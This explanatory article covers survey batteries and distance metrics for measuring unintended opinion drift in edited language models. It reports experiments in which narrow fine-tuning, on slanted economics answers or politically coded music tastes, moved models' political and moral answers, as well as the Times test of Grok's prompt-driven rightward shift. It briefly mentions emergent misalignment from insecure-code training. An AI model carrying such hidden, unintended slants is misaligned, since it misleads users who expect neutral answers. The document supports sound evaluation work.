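# Opinion Surveys as Tests for Unintended Changes in the Views of Edited Language Models

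## What are these survey batteries, and why give them to an edited model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers usually change a model further after its first training, for example to make it more polite or less inclined to flatter, to teach it a company's policies, or to give it a particular character. Any such deliberate change is an edit, and the trait, value or view the developer means to change is the edit's target. As far as anyone knows, a model has no separate setting for each of its opinions, so an edit aimed at one can also alter its answers on matters the developer never thought about. Opinion drift is any such change in the model's answers to questions outside the target.

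One way to look for unintended changes in an edited model's views is to give the model a survey. A researcher asks the unedited model (the model just before the edit) a fixed set of questions, called a battery, then asks the edited model the same questions, or items, in the same wording and compares the answers. Most of the batteries in use were designed for people and come from opinion polls, online political tests and psychologists' questionnaires about morality.

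### Kinds of edit

Fine-tuning trains the model further on a new and usually small collection of examples, shifting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it produces text more like the examples. Weight editing calculates changes to selected weights and makes them directly, most often to replace a single stored association, such as the name of an office-holder. In activation steering, the developer adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. Developers typically find this pattern by comparing the model's activity on texts that display a trait with its activity on texts that lack it. The simplest edit is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

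Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) give an example of this worry in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each one from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers were dry and academic, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation screen. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and gave each copy a battery of American poll questions. They scored how similar its answers were to those of Democrats and Republicans on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 2017 poll about guns, the left-trained model was closer to Democrats by 0.09, and the right-trained model was closer to Republicans by 0.02. On family and relationships, the corresponding figures were 0.10 and 0.03. These figures don't compare either model with the unedited one. But both models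 started as GPT-4.1 and trained on the same questions, none of them about guns or the family, so the slant of the economics answers is the obvious explanation for the difference between them.

New standing instructions can have a similar effect. When Graham and colleagues skipped the training and merely placed five of the left-leaning answers in the unedited model's system prompt, its free-text answers on subjects outside economics moved left as well. Five right-leaning answers did little. (A judge model, that is, a second language model that scores free text, supplied these ratings.)

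An edit to a trait raises the same concern, though less directly. A model made more agreeable might favor more lenient criminal punishment. It might also just agree with more statements, whatever their content, which would look like a change in political views on an agree-or-disagree questionnaire.

### Opinion polls

The standard poll-based battery is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It draws its multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of people across the United States who answer its surveys. Each poll has 67 to 139 of the questions, and roughly 2,500 to 10,200 people answered it. The 15 polls add up to 1,506 questions, which is the total usually given and the one Graham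 and colleagues used, although the text of the original paper has 1,498.

Pew runs these polls to inform the public, the press and policymakers about what Americans think, and it words the questions carefully. Its researchers often try out questions in focus groups and interviews, sometimes start with an open-ended version to learn which answers people give, and test each finished survey on 60 quick respondents before the rest see it. Santurkar and colleagues changed the questions as little as they could. They rewrote questions that relied on an earlier one so that each could stand alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They also sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones. For each question, they computed the answers of the whole panel and of 60 demographic groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

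In a typical item, respondents rate how important it is for gun owners with no children at home to warn visitors who bring children that there are guns in the house. The four options range from essential to something owners should not do. Other items are poorly suited to a model. Pew has asked people how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded, and how much they trust their spouse to handle money responsibly. A model has no guns or spouse, so it is hard to say what a changed answer to either question would mean.

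To put an item to a model, the researcher enters the question with lettered options and records the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next piece of text. Unlike a human respondent's single answer, these probabilities can show a change after an edit even when the favourite answer stays the same, such as a move from 60 to 75 per cent on one option. They are less useful when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent on a single option.

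### Political orientation tests

Pollsters want to learn about a population, whereas the makers of political orientation tests want to tell individuals something about themselves. The best known of these tests is the Political Compass Test. The Wikipedia article *The Political Compass* credits the site to the political journalist Wayne Brittenden and dates its launch to December 2000. The site describes its purpose as helping people, particularly a new generation, see where they stand and whose political company they keep. The test treats left and right as essentially a measure of economics, so it needs a second, social scale for other political views.

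The Political Compass Test has 62 statements. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by topic: 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on one's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. One economic statement is, in effect, that rich people pay too much tax. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The weights are not public (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*), so researchers submit a model's answers to the website and get back two coordinates.

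8 Values is a loosely related test with four axes instead of two. The axes are equality versus markets, nation versus globe, liberty versus authority, and tradition versus progress, and each is scored as a pair of percentages that add up to 100. In a typical item, the respondent agrees or disagrees that balancing the budget matters more than guaranteeing welfare to every citizen. Accounts of the test's origin differ. Kamal and colleagues, who gave it to models before and after fine-tuning, credit the quiz site IDRlabs. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, traces it to a project begun on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2017, and describes 60 questions and slightly different labels for the axes. The copy hosted as CelebrityTypes' *8 Values Political Test* has 70 questions and carries the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and alter the material. The license probably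 explains why there are different versions. The choice of version hardly matters for a before-and-after comparison as long as both models get the same one, but scores from different studies may not be comparable.

The Wahl-O-Mat is a more practical tool, which Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before elections to help voters choose a party. Voters respond to policy statements, this time with a neutral answer available, and the tool reports how closely their responses match the positions the parties supplied. Graham and colleagues gave their edited models the 2021 federal election edition, which has 38 statements, in German. They chose it because German parties do not line up with American ones. If a model fine-tuned on English-language economics also moves from one German party towards another, the change is unlikely to be an artefact of American party labels.

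### Moral questionnaires

Moral questionnaires measure the considerations people weigh when they judge an act right or wrong, which are more basic than their views on policy. The one researchers most often give to models is based on moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to trace moral judgements across cultures to a small set of shared concerns. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, covers five of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

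The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items in two parts. In the first, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as whether somebody acted unfairly are to their moral thinking. In the second, they rate how far they agree with statements, such as that disgusting acts are wrong even when they hurt nobody. Each foundation's score adds up six items and ranges from 0 to 30. Two further questions are included only to catch people who are not paying attention. In one of them, respondents rate how relevant being good at mathematics is to right and wrong.

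Psychologists built the questionnaire to measure how strongly people endorse each foundation, and have used it in hundreds of studies, many about political division. American liberals tend to score a little higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives show roughly the reverse. This link to politics is a large part of the questionnaire's appeal for work on models, because a shift in moral scores may indicate a political shift that the political items missed.

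Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced the successor, MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). The acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and the original questionnaire had performed poorly outside Western samples. Other researchers tested a 20-item version in 27 countries and concluded that people in different places used it too differently for their scores to be compared. Atari and colleagues wrote new items, tested them in 25 populations, and split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions). MFQ-2 therefore has six foundations. It has 36 items, according to Wild, Fobi and Möhring, who tested it on trainee teachers in Ghana.

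A problem like the one with the 27 countries can also arise with models. An edit might change how a model uses a rating scale, say by making it avoid the extremes, without changing anything we would call a moral view. The model's scores would then change for a reason that has little to do with morality.

### From "whose views are these?" to "did the answers move?"

Researchers first used these surveys to describe language models. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans, and found that the answers of several OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison using the moral questionnaire in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They asked a model each question 50 times, took the most common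 rating, and measured how far the resulting five scores were from those of various human groups.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that the GPT-3 model they call DaVinci2 was closest to a group of self-described conservatives. But on OpinionQA, text-davinci-002, very likely the same model, matched liberals best and the very conservative worst. The model may have combined conservative moral ratings with liberal policy answers, or the instruments or the human samples behind them may differ. Either way, the group it matched best depended on the questionnaire.

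A developer checking an edit doesn't need to solve that puzzle, because they are comparing the edited model with the unedited one, not with a human group. They only need to know whether the two versions answer differently. This makes some faults in a battery less serious. If a certain phrasing pushes a model's answers to the left, it should do so for both versions, and subtracting one set of answers from the other should remove the effect. How fully it does so has to be tested. In the fine-tuning experiments of Kamal and colleagues, the effect of fine-tuning on Political Compass scores depended on the wording of the prompt for two of the four models tested. Using identical wording before and after the edit is therefore necessary, but one wording may not be enough.

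Comparing the model's answers before and after an edit also means the developer doesn't have to decide what the model ought to think. Santurkar and colleagues insist that OpinionQA is a probe and not a benchmark to optimise, because matching the average American is not obviously good for a model. The developer only has to assume that an edit should not change anything it was not meant to change. Even that assumption has exceptions, since an unintended shift could be harmless or an improvement, so a difference between the two sets of answers is best read as a reason to look more closely.

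This new purpose requires someone to decide which items the edit is meant to change. If a developer trains a model to favour lower taxes, its answers to the Political Compass's economic statements should change, and only changes elsewhere count as opinion drift. The test's two coordinates are a poor guide because its scoring weights are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which statements moved them. It is much safer to keep the 62 separate answers.

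Measuring how closely a model's answers match those of a human group can also miss a change entirely, though it was the natural measure when the aim was to describe a model's views. After right-leaning economics training in the experiment by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1's similarity to Republicans on OpinionQA rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its similarity to Democrats barely moved, from 0.709 to 0.710. A developer who tracked only similarity to Democrats would have missed this change.

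### Why use surveys at all?

Published surveys spare developers most of the work of writing and checking new questions for every edit. Some researchers do this work themselves. Graham and colleagues, for example, wrote pairs of left- and right-coded options for subjects as remote from politics as holidays and food, and then had to show that the coding was not just their own opinion. They had six language models from different providers relabel the options, along with the music answers used in training, without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals in 92 per cent of 3,107 judgements. Using a published survey also removes the suspicion that the researcher picked the questions on which the effect shows up.

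Published surveys also come with human answers, which help readers judge the size of a change in a model's answers. A shift of 0.04 in similarity means very little by itself, but is easier to interpret next to the distance between Democrats and Republicans on the same questions. For the moral questionnaire, the comparison is with the average scores of politically moderate Americans, which range from 12.6 out of 30 on purity to 20.5 on fairness.

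Surveys also cost less to score than free-text answers. Running all of OpinionQA on two versions of a model takes about 3,000 short queries, each needing a single letter in reply, and a simple script can score them. At that volume, free-text answers usually need a judge model, which may have political leanings of its own. In the economics experiment, the main judge was GPT-4.1, the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned. They rescored the answers with three other judge models, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, and used OpinionQA, the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat as checks that involved no judge.

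But survey batteries also raise three concerns. A battery can reveal drift only on the subjects it covers (coverage). The model's training data may have included the items or their scoring rules (contamination). And an answer that the model had to pick from a list (forced choice) may not amount to an opinion.

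## How are two sets of answers turned into a measure of drift?

The comparison uses fairly simple arithmetic. The developer sets aside the survey items related to the edit's target, gives the rest to the original and edited models, and records how each model's answers are distributed across the listed options. They then measure the difference on each item and combine the differences into totals. Every step involves a choice, and a poor choice can hide a large change.

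### Choosing the items and collecting the answers

A developer can start by using the topic labels that Santurkar and colleagues gave OpinionQA to set aside target items. After fine-tuning a model on free-market economics, a developer would drop the 94 questions labelled economy and inequality. But one question labelled immigration asks how far the growing number of illegal immigrants working in the US contributes to economic inequality. A changed answer there could be an intended effect of the edit or drift on immigration. It is probably safest to report such items separately, and to sort all the items before anyone sees an answer. Similarly, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compared models' Political Compass answers in English, Spanish and French, and the researchers checked all 62 statements for translations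 that changed the meaning before they looked at any responses.

Not every study removes the items on the target topic. Graham and colleagues include the poll on economic inequality in the overall OpinionQA scores for their economics-trained models. These scores therefore mix the intended change with drift, though a breakdown by poll lets readers separate the two.

Both versions must get the same wording, answer options and settings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues sent each statement in a separate call with no record of the earlier ones, so that one answer could not influence the next. They also logged the exact model identifier returned with each reply, since a provider can change a model without changing its public name. Of 3,720 planned calls, 3,711 gave usable answers. When the researchers compared two languages, they used only statements that the model had answered in both. An edited model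 should likewise be compared with the original only on items that both answered. If the edited model stops answering some items and the developer averages whatever each version answered, the two averages cover different sets of items.

When the developer can see the model's probabilities, one query per item is enough. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 as the next piece of text, and everything else has the remaining 0.40. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.60, gives an answer distribution of 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. Santurkar and colleagues leave any "refused" option out of this calculation and report it separately. Some services reveal only the most likely pieces of text. When Santurkar and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI revealed 100 and AI21 Labs revealed 10. If a letter was missing from the list, they gave it the highest probability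 it could have had.

Rescaling can hide a drop in the total probability a model puts on the listed letters. Santurkar and colleagues checked this total for each model and found it was at least 30 per cent on average. If an edit cut it from 90 to 30 per cent, the rescaled distribution might look unchanged, although the edited model would usually open its reply with something other than a listed letter. It makes sense to record the total both before and after the edit.

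When the probabilities are unavailable, the developer can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked four times, so their proportions could only be multiples of a quarter. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked ten times. The counts also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each piece of text is. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and Costa and Vicente used 0.1. A model split 60 to 40 between two options at temperature 1 picks the first about 69 per cent of the time at 0.5 and about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1.

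Low temperatures therefore distort the size of a change. At 0.1, a fall from 70 to 60 per cent almost disappears, while a fall from 55 to 45 per cent becomes a fall from 88 to 12. Keeping only the most likely answer distorts changes even more. Graham and colleagues did so for the Political Compass Test, after averaging the probabilities over two orders of the options, because the official website accepts only one answer per statement.

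### Distance on a single item

Most poll items have ordered options, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". A good measure of change should count a move from the first option to the second as smaller than a move from the first to the last. Some common measures don't take this order into account. Total variation, for example, measures only how much probability has moved between options, so it treats both moves as equal.

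Santurkar and colleagues chose the 1-Wasserstein distance for this reason. Each distribution can be pictured as piles of sand, one per option. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn the first set of piles into the second, where moving all the sand by one option counts as 1 and moving half of it by one option counts as 0.5. When the options are ordered, a quicker way to calculate the distance is to compute each distribution's running total from the first option onwards, then add up the absolute differences between the two running totals at every option except the last.

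In an invented example, a survey item has four options running from left to right. The model's answers are distributed across them as (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) before the edit and (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) afterwards. The running totals for the first three options are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 before, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after. The gaps between these totals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to a distance of 0.5. This change is equivalent to moving 0.2 out of the fourth option, half of it two places to the second option and half three places to the first.

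The largest possible distance on an item with four options is 3, which occurs when everything moves from one end to the other. Dividing the distance by 3 gives 0.167, which can be compared with results from items that have more or fewer options. In general, the divisor is N − 1, where N is the number of options.

Pew sometimes lists a hedging answer last, such as "neither good nor bad" after "very good" and "very bad", though it belongs between them. Santurkar and colleagues correct this by giving "very good" the value 1, "neither good nor bad" 1.5 and "very bad" 2. The two extreme options are then 1 apart, so 1 is the sensible divisor for such an item.

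### Closeness to a group and distance between versions

Santurkar and colleagues used the same distance to compare a model's answers with those of a group of people. For each question, they divided the distance by N − 1 and subtracted the result from 1. Their representativeness score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means the model's answers match the group's exactly on every question, and 0 means they are as far apart as the options allow.

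As with GPT-4.1's similarity to Democrats, this score may stay almost the same after an edit even though the answers have moved. Suppose a group splits evenly between the two middle options of a four-option item. The unedited model always chooses the second option, and the edited model always chooses the third. Each version is 0.5 from the group, so each has a representativeness of 0.833. But the distance between the two versions is 1, or 0.333 after dividing by 3.

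The difference in scores gives a minimum for how far the answers moved. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two sets of answers is never longer than a route through a third. The average distance between the two versions is therefore at least as large as the change in representativeness for any group. When the right-leaning economics training of Graham and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's similarity to Republicans by 0.041, its answers must have moved by at least 0.041 on average, and they may have moved by much more.

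Subtracting one party's score from the other's can hide even more drift, because movement toward both parties cancels out. Graham and colleagues calculate a partisan number by subtracting a model's similarity to Republicans from its similarity to Democrats. After they trained one model on balanced economics answers written in an assistant's chatty tone, its similarity to Democrats rose from 0.709 to 0.725 and its similarity to Republicans from 0.662 to 0.678. Both rose by 0.016, so the partisan number barely changed, going from 0.047 to 0.046. The model may simply have become less certain. People in any large group disagree with one another, so a model that spreads its answers more widely will often come closer to both parties.

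When a developer checks an edit, the main figure should be the direct distance between the two versions' answers, with the human answers used to judge how large that distance is.

### Signed and unsigned shift

After computing a figure for each item, the developer has to combine the figures. The invented example could include a second item with the same two distributions in the opposite order.

| Item | Before | After | Signed shift | Unsigned shift |
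|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.167 | 0.167 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | +0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.167 |

The signed shift is the items' average movement along a named direction, here from left to right. An item's movement is the change in its average answer, with the options numbered 1 to 4, divided by 3. The first item's average falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the second's rises from 2.5 to 3.0, so the two movements cancel. The unsigned shift is the average Wasserstein distance, in which opposite movements do not cancel.

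Shifts can also cancel out within one item. If a model used to split its answers evenly between the two middle options and now splits them evenly between the two extremes, its average answer is still 2.5, but the unsigned shift is 0.333. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned models to write insecure code, then gave them the moral questionnaire while the models played 100 different characters. The ratings moved strongly towards the extremes. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent, and it rose to 48 per cent after a control edit with secure code. A comparison of average ratings could easily fail to show such a change.

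Costa and Vicente measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each rating, they multiplied its share in the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of its first share to its second, then summed over the ratings. The result doesn't show whether ratings rose or fell, and it ignores their order. It becomes infinite if a rating that occurs in the first distribution never occurs in the second, so they added one to every count. They also pooled the ratings from all items before comparing them. Pooling suited their question about how models use the scale, but it would not suit a search for drift. In the table above, the two items swap distributions, so the pooled answers before and after are identical and the divergence is zero.

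A signed shift needs a direction for every item, and poll questions don't come with one. A workable rule is to take the direction from human answers. If Republicans on average answer nearer to the fourth option than Democrats do, movement towards the fourth option counts as movement to the right. Items on which the parties hardly differ have no direction under this rule, so they can count only towards the unsigned shift.

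Graham and colleagues' main measure is signed. They score each free-text answer between a left and a right endpoint, subtract the unedited model's average score from the edited model's for each prompt, and average the differences within a category such as criminal justice. They count the category as affected if this average differs significantly from zero. If answers to half the prompts moved left and answers to the other half moved right by the same amount, the category would count as unaffected.

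The unsigned shift has the opposite weakness. It is above zero even when the model's views have not changed, because sampling noise can only add to it. A small signed shift in the same direction across hundreds of items may be better evidence of drift than a larger unsigned one. Researchers can report both without collecting more data, because both come from the same answers.

Averages over a whole battery also depend on how many questions each topic has. OpinionQA has 198 questions on news, social media, data and privacy, 19 on immigration and 4 on abortion. If an edit moved all four abortion answers from one end of the scale to the other, the unsigned shift over the full battery would rise by less than 0.003. Averaging by topic avoids this problem, although an average over four questions is unreliable.

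### Opposite movements in Grok's answers

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a before-and-after test that the New York Times ran in 2025 on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of Grok by running the system prompts, or standing instructions, that xAI had used at different dates. The edits were changes to these prompts. For instance, by 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and on 11 July it told the chatbot not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

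According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder says only that Grok still leaned left on social topics, not whether its answers there had changed. The social answers also moved left in heise's account, *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, which adds that the gap between subject areas had grown.

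Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a signed average. Suppose that 21 of the 41 answers moved one step right, 14 moved one step left and 6 stayed where they were. The signed shift is then 7 steps over 41 questions, or 0.17 of a step to the right, while the unsigned shift is 35 steps, or 0.85 of a step per question. Someone who saw only the signed figure would conclude that the new instructions had moved Grok slightly to the right, when in this example they had changed most of its answers.

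Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the shift to the right was presumably intended, but the shift to the left on abortion and discrimination presumably was not. An overall average would have hidden this leftward shift.

Shifts can also cancel out over time. heise reports that one update in early July, made just after Grok had praised Hitler, moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed it within days. A comparison of May with mid-July would have missed this shift. The Times found it because it tested each successive prompt. It also put the questions to a business version of Grok that runs without these prompts, and The Decoder reports that the answers were much more neutral. This suggests that the slant came from the prompts and not from the underlying model.

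### What a Political Compass point is worth

A Political Compass coordinate is a signed total too. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its unpublished weights by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the site and fitting a linear formula to the coordinates it returned. On the 50 sets they held out for testing, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 of a point.

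Debevc and colleagues found that 18 statements count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social axis. One statement, that a genuine free market requires limits on multinationals' power to create monopolies, affects neither. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 0.75 to 1.38 points, with an average of 1.11. The same change on a social statement moves the social coordinate by 0.36 to 0.57 points, with an average of 0.47. Economic statements have a larger effect mostly because each axis is 20 points long and far fewer statements count towards the economic one.

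Equal shifts on the economic and social axes don't represent equal changes in the answers. In the language experiment of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right and 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English. The economic shift is equivalent to about four statements going from one extreme answer to the other, and the social shift to about nine.

A few statements can easily account for much of a measured shift. In the comparison between Spanish and English, the five statements that contributed most made up 57 per cent of all the movement on the economic axis and 38 per cent on the social axis. Had every statement contributed equally, five would have made up 28 and 12 per cent. To see whether a shift depended on a handful of statements, Levy Yeyati and colleagues redrew the set of statements at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated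 the shift each time. The model Mistral Large moved 1.7 points to the left on the economic axis from English to Spanish, and the shift kept its sign in more than 99 per cent of the redraws. Its economic shift from English to French was not much smaller, at 1.3 points, but failed the test even at the 90 per cent level. These shifts came from a change of language, but the same check works for shifts caused by an edit.

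Researchers who know the weights can also leave target items out of a coordinate. The scoring formula adds up the item weights, divides by a fixed number and adds a constant. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so each statement's share of a shift is the change in its weight divided by the fixed number. The axis labels don't reliably show which items are target items. Röttger and colleagues put only 14 statements under the economy, so at least four of the 18 that move the economic coordinate must be about something else.

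Under the scoring weights, agreeing moves the score left on half of the economic statements and right on the other half, but the social statements split 31 to 12 between the two ends of their axis. A model that strongly disagreed with everything would score about 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social one. An edit that made a model more likely to agree with statements in general could therefore shift its social score without changing any of its social views.

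A coordinate also mixes the direction of the answers with their strength. Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma 3 model to answer as a centrist. It then chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21 per cent of economic statements, down from 61, and on 26 per cent of social statements, down from 57. The share of answers pointing in the libertarian-left direction changed much less, from 71 to 64 per cent on economic statements and from 70 to 71 per cent on social ones. The model had mostly kept its side on each statement but expressed it more mildly. Weaker answers pull a coordinate towards the centre, much as a change of opinion would.

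### Moral foundation scores

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* can be scored without hidden weights, by averaging the six items for each foundation. The averages are on the same 0-to-5 scale as the items. For politically moderate Americans, they range from 2.1 for purity to 3.4 for fairness.

Each foundation's score averages only six items, three from each part of the questionnaire, so one answer can change it considerably. If a single rating goes from 0 to 5 after an edit, the average rises by 0.83, more than the 0.67 gap between moderates' averages for fairness and authority. Opposite changes also cancel out, so an edit that raised the relevance ratings and lowered the agreement ratings could leave the foundation score unchanged. Separate averages for the two parts would reveal this, as would the unsigned shift over the 30 items.

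If the averages for all five foundations rise by similar amounts, the edited model may simply be giving higher ratings to everything. Subtracting each version's average over all 30 items from its foundation averages removes this shared shift and leaves the changes in relative emphasis. The developer should also compare the answers to the two attention-check questions. If the edited model starts to rate being good at mathematics as highly relevant to right and wrong, its other ratings are probably poor evidence of its moral views.

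## What do the batteries show after training on one narrow opinion or taste?

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its answers across an entire survey. The most detailed evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who gave OpinionQA, the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat to the same copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, some fine-tuned on economics and others on musical taste. Most copies moved in the political direction the researchers expected, and the biggest shift followed training on music. Other experiments with equally narrow data gave less clear results, and one found no transfer of opinions at all.

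### Economics answers and country music

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers to the 200 economics questions. Its instructions described left-leaning economics as stressing market failures and the distribution of income, and right-leaning economics as stressing government failures and incentives. On the best tax base for raising revenue, for example, the right-leaning answer favors low rates and taxes on consumption, on the grounds that taxing capital discourages investment, while the left-leaning answer favors taxing capital and wealth because the rich hold so much of both.

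The writer was another company's model because a language model can pass traits to a closely related model through text that seems unrelated to those traits. This is less likely when the two models come from different families.

The music data consists of 100 casual questions with short answers. When asked to choose between country music and hip-hop, the right-coded speaker picks country and the left-coded speaker picks hip-hop. For children, the right-coded speaker recommends Johnny Cash, Willie Nelson, the Beatles and a little Bach, while the left-coded speaker recommends Stevie Wonder, the Beatles, Janelle Monáe and some of Kendrick Lamar's cleaner songs. No answer mentions a party, a politician or a policy. But the right-coded answer about children also praises lyrics that "aren't filthy", which is a moral attitude as much as a musical one, so the data isn't purely about taste.

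Graham and colleagues trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, so their results can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the new answers from the copies in the table below, because their accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within about one percentage point of the unedited model's 94.6 per cent.

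| Training data | Closeness to Democrats | Closeness to Republicans | Difference | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 | −8.38 | −8.10 | Greens (86%) |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 | −4.00 | −6.62 | Greens (75%) |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 | −10.00 | −9.49 | Die Linke (93%) |
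| Right-coded music | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.058 | +3.38 | +6.10 | AfD (89%) |
| Left-coded music | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.076 | −9.63 | −8.82 | Die Linke (92%) |

(The first three columns of figures come from OpinionQA. Rounding explains the small mismatches between them.)

On OpinionQA, the unedited model's answers were somewhat closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. Training on right-leaning economic views nearly removed this gap, training on left-leaning economic views widened it, and training on a taste for right-coded music reversed it.

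After training on left-leaning economics, the model's closeness to Democrats fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.701. The gap between the parties widened only because closeness to Republicans fell further, from 0.662 to 0.628. Training on right-coded music had a similar effect in the other direction, lowering closeness to Democrats by 0.090 and raising closeness to Republicans by just 0.015. A plausible reason is that these models became more one-sided than either party's supporters.

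The Political Compass results look more dramatic. After training on 100 answers favouring country music and the like, GPT-4.1 moved 11.8 points to the right on the economic axis and 14.2 points towards authoritarianism on the social axis. Under the statement weights that Debevc and colleagues worked out, this is equivalent to switching the answers to about 11 of the 18 economic statements and 30 of the 43 social ones from one extreme to the other.

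Training on left-leaning economics moved the model to −10.00, the left end of the economic scale. The unedited model had already scored −8.38, so the test could record a leftward shift of at most 1.62 points. The larger shift of 4.38 points after training on right-leaning economics therefore doesn't show that right-leaning data has more influence, because the test may not have captured all of the left-trained model's movement.

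For the models trained on economics, opinion drift shows mainly on the social axis, where the shifts were much smaller than on the economic axis. Right-leaning economics moved the model about 1.5 points towards authoritarianism, and left-leaning economics moved it about 1.4 points towards libertarianism, each equivalent to about three social statements. Even these shifts need some caution, because balanced economics answers moved the model further right and further towards authoritarianism than the right-leaning ones did. The music models are a cleaner case because none of the three surveys covers music, so every change counts as drift.

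Training on right-coded music, a preference for American country music, also shifted the model's views on German party politics when it was tested in German with the Wahl-O-Mat. This questionnaire gives two points when the respondent and a party take the same position on a statement, one when exactly one of them is neutral, and none otherwise. Graham and colleagues weighted these points by the model's answer probabilities and expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum. After the training, agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, rose from 24 to 89 per cent, and agreement with Die Linke, on the far left, fell from 83 to 10 per cent.

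A model's views can shift even when the party closest to it stays the same. After training on right-leaning economics, the model was still closest to the Greens, but its agreement with them had fallen by more than 11 points, and its agreement with the pro-market FDP had risen from 49 to 63 per cent.

Tone also affected the results, but not consistently. Graham and colleagues had the economics answers rewritten in the friendly style of a chat assistant, keeping the same arguments. The rewritten right-leaning answers moved the model further than the academic ones on all three surveys, to +1.38 on the Political Compass's economic axis and to 77 per cent agreement with the FDP on the Wahl-O-Mat. The rewritten left-leaning answers had about the same effect as the academic ones on OpinionQA and the Wahl-O-Mat, but hardly changed the Political Compass scores.

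### Other models and more ordinary data

To find out whether the effect was specific to GPT-4.1, Graham and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model from Google. They tested it with their own battery of 159 questions, each pairing a left-coded answer with a right-coded one. The unedited Gemma picked the left-coded answer 39 per cent of the time. This fell to 21 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and 12 per cent after right-coded music, and rose to 46 per cent after left-leaning economics and 54 per cent after left-coded music. The order of the options can inflate such gaps, but the shifts were in the same directions as GPT-4.1's, and music again had a larger effect than economics.

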